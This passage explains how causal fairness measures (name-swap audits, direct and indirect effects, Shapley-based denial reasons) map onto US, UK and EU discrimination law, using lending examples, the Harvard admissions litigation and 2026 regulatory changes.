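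An auditor of software can also investigate a single complaint by rerunning the rejected applicant's file under several names from each group. If the software always gives the same answer to the same file, and accepts the applicant under nearly all the names from one group but nearly none from the other, that is strong evidence that the group the name suggested decided the case. A field experiment on employers gives only averages, because an employer cannot read the same application under a second name as if for the first time.

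Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a gap might still appear under another prompt or with a signal the audit did not try. A swap also cannot resolve a dispute about the mediators, because both versions of the file contain the same ones. If a bank approved loans based on jobs alone, swapping names would never change its decisions. Its critics could accept that result and still call the 17.6-point gap between the groups discrimination.

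## What courts and regulators accept as proof

The 17.6-point gap at a bank that lends based on jobs alone may be lawful or unlawful, depending on what a court compares. In a disparate treatment case, the court asks what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to a different group. In a disparate impact case, it asks how a policy affected a whole group. These questions have different answers for the same bank, and the causal effects researchers use only sometimes correspond to what courts ask.

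### The but-for test

In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court decided that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a court should alter a single fact and ask whether the decision would have been different. A fact that makes such a difference is a but-for cause. An event can have several but-for causes, as when a collision happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to a second reason for a dismissal.

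This is close to a controlled direct effect for one person, but the test does not specify what to hold fixed. Gorsuch compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the two differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. The Court had to choose which comparison to use, and a majority chose Gorsuch's.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, a worker can also win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. An audit that counts only decisions that change when the attribute is changed could therefore miss a violation.

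Claimants rarely have a model they can rerun, so they often rely on regressions. In Bazemore v. Friday (1986), a case about the pay of Black employees, the Supreme Court held that leaving out some relevant variables normally makes a regression less persuasive but does not make it inadmissible. Courts therefore consider estimates that would not meet the conditions for identifying a causal effect, and the two sides argue about the omitted variables.

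### Cause in disparate impact cases

A disparate impact claim alleges that a policy caused a disparity. In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act but set a "robust causality requirement". A claimant has to identify the policy that caused the disparity, because defendants are not liable for those they did not create.

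A plaintiff can prove disparate impact without showing that race caused the disparity. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), which founded the doctrine, a power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not created the state's segregated schools, but its requirement turned a gap in schooling into a gap in jobs, and it could not show that the diploma was related to the work.

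In the lending example, the question is how much of the gap would disappear if the bank stopped weighing jobs. Replacing the job term with its average would cut the gap from 24.6 points to 7, a fall of 17.6. The indirect effect of group membership through jobs accounts for 16 of those points. The other 1.6 originate in region of birth, but the bank's policy still produces them. The interventional attribution to the job column is also 17.6 points. It was a poor measure of the effect of group membership, but it is the correct figure here, at least when the rule is a plain sum and the bank leaves its other weights unchanged.

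If the claimant proves the disparity, the defendant can defend the policy by showing that it serves a business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Path-specific fairness has no equivalent of this last step, since it can permit a path even if a less harmful rule would do as well.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

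EU directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Despite the similar names, the distinction British judges have drawn does not match the one between direct and indirect causal effects.

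In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a public swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. Although the council meant only to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have got in free but for his sex. In a causal graph, sex affects pension status, which affects the price, so the effect of sex on price is mediated. The judges treated the discrimination as direct because the pension age itself depended on sex.

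In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody could identify why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, because indirect discrimination requires a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, not between the protected characteristic and the treatment. Claimants could therefore succeed even if no analyst could tell whether the reason for the gap was a mediator or a confounder.

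### Where the causal translation fails

People often equate the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. Plečko and Bareinboim's version also counts spurious effects that business necessity does not excuse. It fits the cases above better but still has exceptions.

A protected attribute can lawfully have a direct effect on a decision. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's latest credit rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. No other protected attribute may be a variable in the score.

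A decision can also be disparate treatment without any direct effect. Suppose two lenders use the same formula to charge more in the same neighbourhoods. The first found that neighbourhood predicts repayment, while the second chose it to keep out a racial group. Their models, causal graphs and attributions are identical, but only the second lender has committed disparate treatment. The CFPB rule covers this case by prohibiting neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. The evidence distinguishing the lenders would be emails, meeting minutes and records of whether anyone checked neighbourhood against repayment.

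Grabowicz and colleagues accept the first half of the translation but reject the second, because business necessity can excuse using an input that the attribute affects. They add that courts consider what decision-makers knew and intended, so a developer who tried in good faith to remove discrimination might escape liability even if the underlying model of past decisions was wrong.

Repairing a model can itself create a legal problem. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A lender that subtracts the estimated effect of race from each applicant's score, as the fair car insurer did with its rule x − a, would invite the same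 claim. Averaging race out of a model is probably easier to defend, because applicants whose other inputs match then get the same score.

### The Harvard admissions case

Students for Fair Admissions, a campaign group, accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. At the trial in 2018, the economist Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University testified for the group, and the economist David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Harvard. Both had analysed six years of admissions records.

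Arcidiacono and Card disagreed most about the personal rating, a score that Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness, courage and integrity, based on essays, letters and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had lower personal ratings but higher academic ratings than white applicants. Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race affected it. Card included it because it recorded things that mattered for admission and appeared nowhere else in the data.

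The table gives the estimated average effect on the chance of admission of being Asian American rather than white.

| Model | Personal rating left out | Personal rating included |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono | About 1 percentage point lower | More than half of that penalty remains |
| Card | About a third of a point lower | Less than a tenth of a point lower, not statistically significant |

These figures look small because Harvard admitted only about 5% of ordinary applicants. In a later paper with Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, Arcidiacono calculated that Asian Americans would have been admitted at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. The rating explains only part of the difference between the economists' results. For example, Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes and the children of alumni, whereas Card included them and analysed each year separately. But the two versions of Card's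 model differ only in the rating, so the rating alone determined whether the penalty was statistically significant.

The personal rating is a possible mediator. A model that includes it estimates the effect of race that does not pass through the rating, and a model that omits it adds the part that does. In Card's model that part is roughly a quarter of a point. Whether Harvard is responsible for it depends on how the lower ratings arose:

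- Harvard's officers may have marked Asian Americans down for the same file. This would be disparate treatment by Harvard, and including the rating would hide it.
- Teachers may have written cooler letters about Asian Americans, and the officers may have scored the letters accurately. The discrimination would then be the teachers'.
- The applicants may have differed in ways that the officers saw and the data did not record. Leaving the rating out would then create a false penalty.

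Neither regression can separate these explanations. Employment lawyers call a control variable "tainted" if the defendant's own bias may have affected it. Both economists treated Harvard's overall rating as tainted and left it out, because officers openly considered race when assigning it, but they disagreed about whether the personal rating was tainted too. A better test would have removed names and other signs of race from a sample of files and had new officers rate them. If the gap in ratings had vanished, that would have been strong evidence for the first explanation.

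Judge Allison Burroughs considered models with and without Harvard's personal rating of applicants. In 2019, she found that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans, though she acknowledged that unconscious bias might have affected the ratings. An appeals court upheld her decision. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because it openly used race in admissions, but did not decide which side's economist had the right model.

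### Reasons for refusing credit

Attribution enters credit law mainly through a US lender's separate duty to give applicants the specific main reasons for refusing them credit. The 2026 rule left this duty in place. Lenders with machine-learning models often use Shapley values to find these reasons. For traditional scorecards, the official commentary on the credit rules suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. When the score is a plain sum, this method ranks the factors in the same order as interventional Shapley values.

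Suppose the bank in the lending example lends to everyone who scores at least 0.62. A woman from group 0 has a stable job but comes from the less favoured region, so she scores 0.60 and the bank refuses her. Compared with the average score of 0.475, her job adds 0.20, her region subtracts 0.05 and her group subtracts 0.025. The bank would give region as its main reason. But if she had been in group 1 with the same job and region, she would have scored 0.65 and got the loan. Her group was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, as was her region.

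The stated reason is accurate, but it isn't evidence about discrimination. It compares her with the average applicant, while the but-for test compares her with the same applicant in another group. If the bank deleted the group column and retrained the model, group could never appear among the stated reasons, even if region and jobs had taken over part of group's influence. A notice that cited the lack of a stable job also wouldn't show why the applicant didn't have one. A large collection of notices could help a claimant find a policy to challenge, but the claimant would still need to compare the groups.

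### The US retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The credit regulations had recognised this liability since 1977 as the "effects test". In April 2026, the CFPB removed the test from the regulations and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such liability.

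The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. Opponents answered that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the Griggs approach for credit. They also noted that punitive damages under the statute depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that intention comes in degrees. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, and the National Consumer Law Center condemned the result in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

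Two civil rights groups and two companies that help lenders detect and explain discrimination in credit models have sued over the revised Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, according to a later Consumer Finance Monitor article (2026). The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

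Disparate impact still applies under other laws. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and some state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also allow such claims. The bank that looks only at jobs could therefore still face a federal disparate impact claim over its mortgages, but under the new rule it could not face one over its car loans. The law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the bureau has also told Congress it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looks for direct evidence of intent. Under that policy, an estimated direct effect like the one in the New York mortgage study would at most be a reason to start looking for such evidence.

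The same rule also sets a demanding causal test for special credit programmes for underserved people. For-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. A lender that uses another protected characteristic, such as religion, needs evidence that each participant would otherwise be denied the credit because of that characteristic. Records can rarely establish such a counterfactual about an individual.

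### The EU AI Act

The EU has kept its law on indirect discrimination but postponed its new duties on AI. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

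The amendment also affects who can run a causal audit, because almost every method requires data on each person's group. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to bias checks on other AI systems, but the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Whoever holds the data may not pass them to other parties and must delete them once the bias has been corrected. These conditions protect privacy, but they could prevent an outside expert from repeating a disputed analysis with a different list of mediators.

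The Act does not specify a measure of bias. It refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so providers still face the questions that courts decide under the equality directives, including which criteria an organisation can justify.

### Proposals to require causal evidence

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions publish a causal graph, with each path marked as allowed or disallowed, before they use a model. An auditor would then calculate the "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the disallowed paths only. A signed record would tie every decision to the published graph, so that an institution could not choose a more convenient graph after a complaint.

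The test used 10,000 artificial loan applicants, with characteristics matched to summary figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The proposed limit was 5%. The rate was zero when gender affected decisions only through allowed mediators, and 43% when there was direct discrimination. But leaving the direct arrow from gender to the decision out of the causal graph lowered the rate for the same discriminatory model to 1.2%, so it passed.

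This is a serious weakness if the institution under investigation draws the graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş recommend expert review, which would help more with a missing direct arrow than with a disputed mediator, because an auditor with access to the model can test for the arrow. They also report a puzzling 39% rate of discrimination through age as a proxy for gender. In their equations gender has no effect on age, so changing gender should not change anyone's decision by that route.

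Publishing the causal graph in advance is still a good idea. If Harvard had been required to declare before the lawsuit whether its personal rating was an allowed mediator, and to test its admissions officers for bias, the economists would have had less to argue about.

### What a ruling or rule would have to specify

A court or regulator that wanted to settle these disputes would need to decide several things that current law leaves open or decides case by case:

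- **What to change.** Changing an applicant's group gives 5 points in the lending example, and changing the bank's policy on jobs gives 17.6.
- **What to hold fixed.** The rule would have to cover scores that the decision-maker's own staff produce, such as Harvard's personal rating, and say what evidence shows that they are free of bias.
- **Which inputs are justified, and how much weight they may carry.** Otherwise a lender could defend a cut-off that widens the gap from 24.6 points to 44 by pointing out that it depends only on jobs.
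- **Whether a disparity counts if the attribute did not cause it.** The British judges in Essop did not require claimants to explain the disparity. A regulator that adopted counterfactual fairness would exclude the part that comes through region of birth.
- **Who bears the risk of a missing variable.** Unrecorded savings made a fair bank look discriminatory. If lenders had to hand over the files that their staff or software used, the side with the information would bear that risk.

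A regulator could settle most of these points for a whole industry before any lender knew its own results. For home loans, it could publish a list of permitted inputs and require lenders to test their models by changing the protected attribute and its known proxies. The list would still be open to political dispute, but experts in a lawsuit could no longer choose the one that suited their client.
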